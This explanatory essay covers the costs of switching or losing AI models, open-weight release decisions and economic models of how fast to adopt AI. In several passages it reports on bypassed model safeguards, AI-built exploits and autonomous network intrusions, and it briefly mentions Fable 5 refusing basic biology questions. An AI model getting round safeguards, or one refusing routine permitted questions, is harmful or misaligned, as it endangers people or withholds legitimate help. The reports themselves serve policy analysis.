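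Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in saying so and gave no measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

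The department could leave because other companies already had models of similar quality. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and after protests added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted. A country that wanted to abandon light-water reactors in 1970 had no similar choice of well-developed alternatives. Arthur modelled how each user of a technology makes it more attractive to the next. That effect had tied the department to Claude but had not yet driven Claude's competitors out of the market.

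The department also had time to replace Claude, which kept working throughout the phase-out because Anthropic could not switch it off. The department kept using Claude during a war, while officially calling Anthropic a security risk. Spreading the move over seven months let staff test each replacement before they relied on it. As with the removal of lead from American petrol, an instant cut-off would have cost far more.

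Smaller defence companies were quicker to drop Claude. In early March, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

An organisation that can easily replace its current model can still find it hard to do without a better one. Parts of the government soon returned to Anthropic. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether the October report of a complete end to Claude's use covers the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department.

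### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Three days later, it received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

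*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the directive followed work by Amazon researchers, who had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. The government feared that people could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

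Customers lost two models but kept all of Anthropic's others. Someone who had been using Fable 5 for programming could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or turn to a competitor. Because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, few companies could have rebuilt their work around it. The suspension therefore showed how suddenly customers can lose access to a model, but not how disruptive the loss can be once they depend on it. If the government had suspended a model that companies had used for two years, they would have had to adapt prompts and workflows and retrain staff, as the Pentagon did, but without a phase-out period.

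On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after the cut-off. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8. Within days users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and handled fewer programming tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would also go to Opus 4.8 while it improved the safeguards. A company that had waited for Fable 5 would have had to test it again.

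### What a loss of access costs

The cost of losing a model, like the benefit of the Hells Canyon dam, depends on the next best alternative. Suppose a company gains 100 a day from the best model and would gain 90 from a rival it has already tested. A 19-day suspension costs it 190 if it switches to the rival, or 1,900 if it has nothing else ready. If the chance of such a suspension is one in ten each year, keeping the rival ready is worth up to 171 a year, a tenth of the difference between the two losses.

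This calculation assumes that the rival stays available when the first model is withdrawn. That is a safe assumption if one company has a technical failure or a dispute with a customer, but less safe if a government intervenes. At about the time of the suspension, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European bank that has contracts with two American companies could lose access to the newest models from both for the same reason, just as one solar storm could disable two sets of navigation satellites.

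If the bank's only remaining option is worth 40 a day, losing both for 19 days costs it 1,140, six times as much as losing one. A fallback from another country protects against this, and so does a model the bank has already downloaded, which nobody can withdraw. Either may be less capable, so the bank has to weigh a small daily loss against a rare but larger one. It can avoid the daily loss by using the best model every day and only testing the fallback occasionally.

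A single 19-day suspension is weak evidence of how often such orders will come, but before June a customer might have put the chance close to zero. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused the suspension of general access to a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide for businesses *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality. Such checks could let American users keep access under a similar order, but they would not help foreign users.

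### How portability changes the decision to adopt

Companies can lower their exit cost before they adopt by building systems that work with more than one model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) works out how much this matters when AI is improving quickly. Tewari belongs to Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes affect. The paper is purely theoretical, so readers can check the algebra, but it offers no evidence about how portable real systems are.

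In the model, a company can deploy AI now or wait one period to see how much it improves. Suppose deployment costs 12 and the company cannot recover the money. AI yields 10 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to yield 10 again or, if developers make a great deal of progress, 30. For simplicity, later gains are not discounted and the company learns nothing from using AI.

Let *r* be the share of later progress that an installed system can use without new spending. If *r* is 0, the company is stuck with its original model, and if *r* is 1, it can use each new model as it arrives.

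A company that deploys now pays 12 and gets 10 at once. The average yield later is 20, which is 10 more than today's, and the company captures a share *r* of that improvement. Deploying now is therefore worth

10 − 12 + 10 + 10*r* = 8 + 10*r*.

A company that waits will deploy only if AI has improved, because paying 12 to get 10 would lose money. Waiting is worth

½ × 0 + ½ × (30 − 12) = 9.

Deploying now is better if 8 + 10*r* is more than 9, that is, if *r* exceeds 0.1. It is therefore worth immediately installing a system that can use a fifth of later progress, but not a completely rigid one.

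The size of the long-run gain doesn't affect the adopt-now rule, but it matters here because a company that adopts early may collect less of that gain than one that waits. Suppose AI will yield either 10 or 50 in the second period. Waiting is then worth 19 and deploying now is worth 8 + 20*r*, so deploying now is better only if *r* exceeds 0.55. The prospect of faster progress makes AI more valuable but can also be a reason to delay installing it, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox.

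A company can also run a pilot, a small trial that brings in nothing immediately but teaches staff how to use AI well. Suppose a pilot costs 1 and raises the company's return from any later model by a fifth. If AI yields 30 in the second period, the company gets 36, or 24 after paying for deployment. If AI has not improved, the company gets 12 and breaks even. The pilot is worth ½ × 24 − 1 = 11, more than waiting is worth.

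| Situation | Best alternative to deploying now | Value of deploying now | Share of progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later yield of 10 or 30 | Waiting, worth 9 | 8 + 10*r* | 0.10 |
| The same, with a pilot available | Pilot, worth 11 | 8 + 10*r* | 0.30 |
| Later yield of 10 or 50, no pilot | Waiting, worth 19 | 8 + 20*r* | 0.55 |

The pilot is worthwhile only if its lessons still apply after a change of model. Knowing which tasks suit AI and how to check its output will still be useful with next year's model, but a collection of prompts tuned to this year's may not be.

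Tewari assumes that portability is free, but acknowledges that it is not. Software that has to work with several models takes longer to build and may not make full use of any of them. In the basic example, raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 adds 5 to the value of deploying now, but the company should pay no more than 4 for this increase, because at any higher price it would do better to wait.

Competition weakens the case for waiting. If the company loses 1 by waiting because customers go to its rivals, waiting is worth only 8, and adopting even a rigid system is just as good.

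The model also leaves out the possibility of losing an AI model already in use, as users did in 2026. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the company has to change supplier before the second period, and that the change costs 4. The expected cost is 1, so deploying now is worth 7 + 10*r*, and *r* has to exceed 0.2 instead of 0.1. Portability helps with this too, since the same design that lets a company adopt a better AI model makes it cheaper to replace one that has been withdrawn. Portability also fits the Pentagon's new policy of using several suppliers, but running several AI models does not make a system portable if each task still depends on one of them.

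### Leaving a supplier is not leaving AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, and most people who lost Fable 5 could use another Claude model the same evening. In both cases, the exit cost *K* was the cost of changing suppliers for users who could keep working with AI. Neither case shows that a society could give up AI in seven months or in 19 days.

The department's reliance on AI seems to have grown while it was removing Claude. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. A rule like that makes people better at using AI from any supplier, but gives them less practice at working without it.

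Switching suppliers can hide dependence on AI itself. A department that has changed models once without much trouble may feel that it can stop using AI whenever it likes. It would learn more by having a group of analysts work without AI for a month and comparing their speed and errors with those of colleagues who still had it.

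## Open-weight models: a release that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic and its partners controlled the computers the model ran on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for anyone to copy and run, so nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. This protects users from losing the model, but it also means the developer can't recall it if it proves dangerous.

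*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open source only if its developers release the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its data as fully as the usual definition of open source requires.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or switch the model off. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because people can share copies and run them on private machines.

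The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. At one byte each, the 320 billion weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes expensive servers, but anyone can rent those.

Some safeguards are built into the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can also get around these, by training the model further or by wording requests cleverly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help once developers have lost control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

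In the adopt-now rule, the exit cost *K* of a published model is therefore prohibitive, and the loss if the model proves dangerous is the whole harm, *H*. Most people eventually move on to better models, but an old copy can still do whatever harm it could do at first, unless defences have improved.

### What users gain

The clearest benefit is low cost, though attackers get the same low prices. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a company network. At list prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. On separate tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

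A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. A company can build on one knowing that no supplier will change or retire it, an assurance Fable 5's users did not have. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

Open models also give the leading companies more competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) could do many of the programming tasks that had earned Anthropic its fortune. They reported that Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI had handled for its business customers at the end of March.

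Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. Large companies were unlikely to provide these gains. But they come from small or specialised models, so they are a weak argument for publishing the most capable ones.

The immediate benefit, *b*, of publishing a new model is only what it adds to the open models people already have. This is usually much smaller than the benefit of open models in general.

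### What attackers gain

Most of the evidence on harm concerns hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to obtain. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

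Hosted models can do such things too, but their developers can watch for abuse and block it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted models. AISI, which does not sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

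These tests show what attackers could do with the models, but not how many attacks would have failed without the models, which is the number a developer would most like to know before publishing.

### How far open models are behind

If someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, holding one back only delays public access to those capabilities. The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be.

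*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for hacking ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
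| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models from six to seven months before late October. Its weights had been public for about two months by then, so the gap at release was probably nearer five months.

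It also depends on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5, a closed model only two months older, on a benchmark for finding known security flaws. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, so it may do better on such a benchmark than in general.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking. But AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

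### What a delay is worth

The gap is a fair estimate of how much earlier the world would get an open model as good as the best closed one if the company that made it published it. For a company that is already behind, the relevant number is the time until somebody else publishes an open model as good as its own. When the weights of Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December, a better open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been available to download for almost four weeks. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index and Kimi scored 337. Holding Ergo back would have protected nobody, unless it has some dangerous ability that the index misses.

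Now suppose a developer has a model that would be the best open one, and people would use it for two years. It would yield a benefit of 10 a month if it is safe and do net harm of 100 a month if it is dangerous. Three months of testing would show which it is.

Waiting for the result gives up 30 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, waiting avoids all the harm that the release would have caused, which depends on when that harm would have stopped or would have happened anyway. With *p* as the chance that the model is dangerous and *H* as that harm, releasing it immediately is right only if

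(1 − *p*) × 30 > *p* × *H*.

| Type of release | Harm caused if the model is dangerous | Release now if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and switched off after one month | 100 | 23% |
| Open, with an equal open model due in three months | 300 | 9% |
| Open, with an equal open model due in six months | 600 | 5% |
| Open, with no equal for two years | 2,400 | 1.2% |

A rival three months behind makes immediate publication much easier to justify, but the fact that somebody else will do it anyway is not enough on its own. If the chance of danger is one in five, the developer should still wait, although it can offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime. The rival's release will also bring the benefits of an open model, so a developer that counts only three months of harm should count only three months of benefit.

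The rival's release date may also depend on what the developer does, since competitors can study published weights and build on them. If five companies each expect another to publish within three months, each can justify going first on the grounds that it does little harm, and the capability becomes public as soon as the fastest of them can produce it.

### When the release is the first of its kind

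When a capability is new, nobody knows how long others will take to match it, and people have not yet prepared for it. Delaying the release can then prevent harm permanently, because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses that attackers would have exploited.

Suppose defenders need six months with a new model to repair the worst flaws it can find. Open access does net harm of 30 units a month until they finish and yields a net benefit of 5 units a month afterwards. Publishing immediately causes a loss of 180 units over those six months. If the developer gives defenders private access first, publishing after three months reduces the loss to 90, and publishing after six months avoids it. Waiting longer gives up 5 units a month for no further protection. The best delay in this example is therefore the time defenders need, however far behind rivals are. A rival that publishes sooner will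 cut that delay short.

Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later.

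The five months helped, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Lee's experiment shows that a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Defenders therefore need enough time to distribute fixes as well as find flaws. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws were still open when GLM-5.3 arrived.

They may soon need to prepare again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with no human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was public in October, so if open models stay six to seven months behind, an open model that can do the same may appear in the first half of 2027. It could take longer, since past gaps are a poor guide to how quickly open models can match a sudden jump in ability.

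### Learning before the weights are public

A developer can learn about a model by staging access, giving it first to a few trusted users, then to more, and publishing the weights last. Every stage except the last is reversible. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tried the model. In the six-month example, a two-week delay would avoid a loss of 15 out of 180. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

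Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. The screening and monitoring protect only the version that Z.ai hosts, so a trial with those systems running is weak evidence of what people will do with the weights.

Testing for the worst case avoids this problem. The testers remove the safeguards, give the model good tools, and try to make it as harmful as a determined attacker could. AISI switched off the safeguards in its December tests to measure what the models could do. Such tests can still underestimate the danger. AISI thinks its results for open-weight models were slightly too low because it did not tune its methods to each model. Attackers will have years to do so, with tools that do not exist when the developer runs its tests. AISI's summer tests may also have overstated the danger,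 because their simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

The developer can also wait to publish a model's weights until hosted models of the same ability have been in wide use for, say, six months. This gives people time to learn about harms from models that can still be switched off. It works best for harms that show up quickly among ordinary users. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because hosted models have safeguards meant to prevent it, and six months would have been too short to reveal a slow harm like that of leaded petrol. Users also have to wait six months longer for each improvement.

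*Beyond the Binary* recommends combining such methods in tiers, so that a developer opens a model further only after showing that doing so is safe. In the table's terms, this means asking for more evidence as the exit cost rises.

### What governments can require

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible model releases among ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and calls for stronger ones. It also calls for evidence of safety before release, independent checks of developers' claims, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. A government could use that power to halt a hosted model at any time, but it would have to act on an open-weight model before the weights were published.

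The committee recognised that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that cheap Chinese models could become widely embedded in the British economy. Like a single company acting alone, Britain would therefore delay very little by banning publication on its own. An agreement that included the United States and China could delay a great deal. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

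The US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it does not so far cover open ones. If the aim is to catch mistakes that nobody can correct later, open models need this review more than closed ones do.

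### The case for publishing anyway

Defenders of openness reply that secrecy no longer stops attackers from getting these abilities and mostly withholds them from the people under attack. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* makes the first point, and interprets a joint warning from the Five Eyes (the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security agencies) as an admission that governments can no longer restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. Z.ai makes the second point, arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need advanced defensive tools as much as the large organisations to which a closed developer grants access.

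There is some evidence for this. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. This seems the stronger argument when a capability is new, since giving both sides the same tool at once favours the side that can use it sooner. Once an equally capable open model is in circulation, attackers already have it, and another release mainly gives defenders a cheaper or better choice. The case for openness is therefore strong for a model like Ergo, but not for the first open model that can do what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's tests.

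## How fast to deploy AI: models of learning, harm and delay

A developer decides when to publish a model, but a society also has to decide how quickly to build AI into its work. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted every leading developer to join the pause, outsiders to be able to verify it, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. It proposed that companies and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, but no leading company paused.

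Economists soon asked whether slowing down makes sense while the harms of AI are unknown. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that it often does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that speeding up is often better. They disagree mainly because they assume different things about how people discover a technology's harms. Both models are about how widely people use AI, whereas the letter was about how capable the next systems would be.

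### What slower adoption would cost

Deploying AI slowly means giving up immediate benefits, and nobody has a firm estimate of their size. In January 2025 the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan said that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. When an opposition MP asked for the evidence, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the number came from a 2023 report by the consultancy Public First for Google. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also gave the government's newer central estimate of £120 billion in 2030, with a range of £55 billion to £140 billion, and called these numbers "hugely uncertain". Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, notes that Public First's report gave the £400 billion figure only "under the right conditions", and that Narayan did not withdraw it.

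In *AI Skills Boost* (2026), the government bases its range on an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In the middle case, output is about 10 per cent higher by 2034, when adoption reaches 47 per cent. Adoption in 2030 is 19 per cent, about two fifths of the 2034 level, so the gain that year is also about two fifths as large. That is 4.1 per cent of an economy of £2,840 billion, or £117 billion. The calculation assumes that AI does not become significantly more capable, an assumption that was already out of date by the time Narayan used it.

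A country that adopts AI a year later still gets most of the gain, so the central figure, even if right, is too large to use as *b* in the adopt-now rule. If the whole adoption curve in the government's example shifted a year later, the gain in 2030 would be £94 billion instead of £117 billion. The delay would cost about £24 billion in that year, or 0.8 per cent of output, and more in each of the next few years as adoption speeds up. A six-month delay would cost about £12 billion in 2030. These sums are large, but much smaller than the headline numbers that ministers and companies quote.

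### Harm that time reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. After a disaster, every sector would like to go back to the old technology, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

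Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the risk of disaster by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a steady average rate, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Let *N* and *O* be a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and let *D* be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*. In their main example, a sector should switch when

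*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O* ÷ (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1) × *N* ÷ (ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the gain from using AI this year. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what a trapped sector would lose over all future years, with ρ as the discount rate and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ as the growth rates of the two technologies. The sector would lose the output it could have had from the old technology and suffer damage greater than AI's output.

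Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 20 per cent to begin with, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to include lesser disasters. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using AI would be trapped, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Putting these values into the formula gives the following rates of adoption:

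| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI if it adds 0.6 points to yearly growth | Sectors using AI if it adds 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growth case and, surprisingly, almost 60 in the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more relative to the present. A yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71 at their discount rate, while one that grows by 3.8 per cent has a present value of 500. A few years' delay then does little harm by comparison.

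This result depends on the discount rate. At 6 per cent instead of 4, the faster-growing technology spreads faster. Under the same formula, 69 per cent of sectors use it after 20 years, compared with 27 per cent for the slower-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth favours wider adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than AI's output.

The long delay also depends partly on the assumption that AI is no better than the old technology on the first day, so sectors initially lose almost nothing by waiting. If AI started out 50 per cent more productive and then added 0.6 percentage points to growth, the formula implies that 12 per cent of sectors would adopt it immediately and all of them within about 29 years. The size of the immediate benefit matters here, as it does in the adopt-now rule.

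In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax could correct this if governments knew the damage in each sector. If a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output and companies would bear two thirds of it, the tax would start at about 36 per cent of output in the slower-growth case. Governments are unlikely to know the damage that precisely, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that keeps AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and lets companies in other sectors choose freely.

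### Harm that only use reveals

Gans agrees that adoption may be hard to reverse, but in his model people learn whether AI is harmful by using it. If it is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so the chance is zero if nobody does.

When adoption is reversible, using AI is valuable both for its output and for what the planner learns from it. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may want to adopt it everywhere, find out, and stop if necessary. When adoption is irreversible, the best choice depends on the planner's initial beliefs. An optimist should hold back somewhat in case AI proves more harmful than expected, while a pessimist, who would otherwise never adopt AI, may want to try it on a limited scale.

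Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and thinks it works for products such as medicines and building materials, because they behave in use much as they did in testing. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A school trial might show that chatbots make homework harder to assess, but not how students and teachers would adapt over ten years. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once everyone uses it.

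Developers can learn from use without full adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies "beta testing", in which a developer tries an algorithm on a small group before general release. It finds that compulsory testing alone is not enough, because a developer can still release an algorithm whose harm falls mostly on others. Combining testing with liability for that harm comes close to the best outcome, provided that tests are cheap. Economists differ on how to classify this model, though the classification matters less for policy than the size of the trial needed. Gans treats it as learning without adoption, since the test group can be tiny, while later work on speed limits groups it with learning by doing.

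Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also prefers liability to bans in many cases, because companies that expect to pay for harm will consider the risk and respond to new information. He mentions leaded petrol as a technology that governments eventually replaced, but that case is a reason to doubt the assumption in both his models that full adoption quickly reveals the truth about a technology.

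### One gamble, two sources of news

An example based on Gans's model shows how much the source of learning matters. Suppose a country can use AI for two periods, and full use yields a benefit of 10 per period. There is a 20 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case full use also causes damage of 40 per period. One period of full use without learning is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average.

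If evidence about AI's safety arrives with time, a country that waits learns whether AI is safe before the second period and adopts it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the evidence comes only from using AI, a country that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth only 2.

| Can the country stop using AI? | Where the news comes from | Value of waiting | Value of full adoption now | Best choice |
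|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Time | 8 | 10 | Adopt fully |
| Yes | Use | 2 | 10 | Adopt fully |
| No | Time | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| No | Use | 2 | 4 | Adopt in two thirds of the economy |

When adoption is irreversible, how much AI the country should use in the first period depends on how it learns about harm. If it learns as time passes, it should use none. If it learns through use, it should adopt AI in two thirds of the economy, which is worth 4.7. This gives it a two-thirds chance of discovering any harm and leaves a third of the economy free of AI if the news is bad.

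With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the source of the news decides the reversible case too. Full adoption is then worth 5. Waiting is worth 7 if time brings the news and 0 if only use does. When learning requires use and adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 40 per cent chance of harm, although a single period of use breaks even at 25 per cent. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 prints a formula that would put the limit at 67 per cent, but its own expression for the expected value gives 40.)

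Gans also suggests investing in ways to limit the damage, such as better cybersecurity and help for people who lose their jobs. In the irreversible case where information about the harm arrives as time passes, adopting immediately is better than waiting if the possible damage is below 30 per period. Preparing for harm can therefore justify a faster rollout even before anyone knows whether the harm will occur.

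### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. It learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and always knows at least as much as the regulator. But it favors the technology more than society does, either because it captures more of the gains or because it bears less of the harm.

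They recommend a cap on how far the company may go in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The company can go more slowly without penalty and pays no tax below the cap. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it where it is.

This rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company may be learning in private. The company is keener than society to deploy, so any reason it has for staying below the cap, such as a bad test result or a wish to see more evidence, would make society want to hold back too. Society can therefore expect to do at least as well as if the regulator were in direct control. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, this rule is the only one that both provides the guarantee and never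 gives the regulator reason to abandon the rule later.

A tax does not offer the same protection. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows how a tax can fail in a model where learning happens only by doing. Each step without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, and it remains just willing to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme.

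In the example above, suppose companies bear only half of the damage. They will then adopt AI fully and irreversibly in the first period, whether the news comes with time or only through use. Full adoption is worth 4 to society. If the news comes with time, capping first-period adoption at zero raises this value to 8. If it comes only through use, a cap of two thirds raises the value to 4.7.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should allow adoption in a third of the economy:

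| Cap in the first period | Value if time brings the news | Value if only use does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the economy | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| One third | 6.7 | 4.0 | **5.3** |
| Two thirds | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| All of it | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A moderate start is therefore a reasonable response to Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman, at least until someone settles it for the harm in question. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early use in a few sectors might teach people how to use AI safely.

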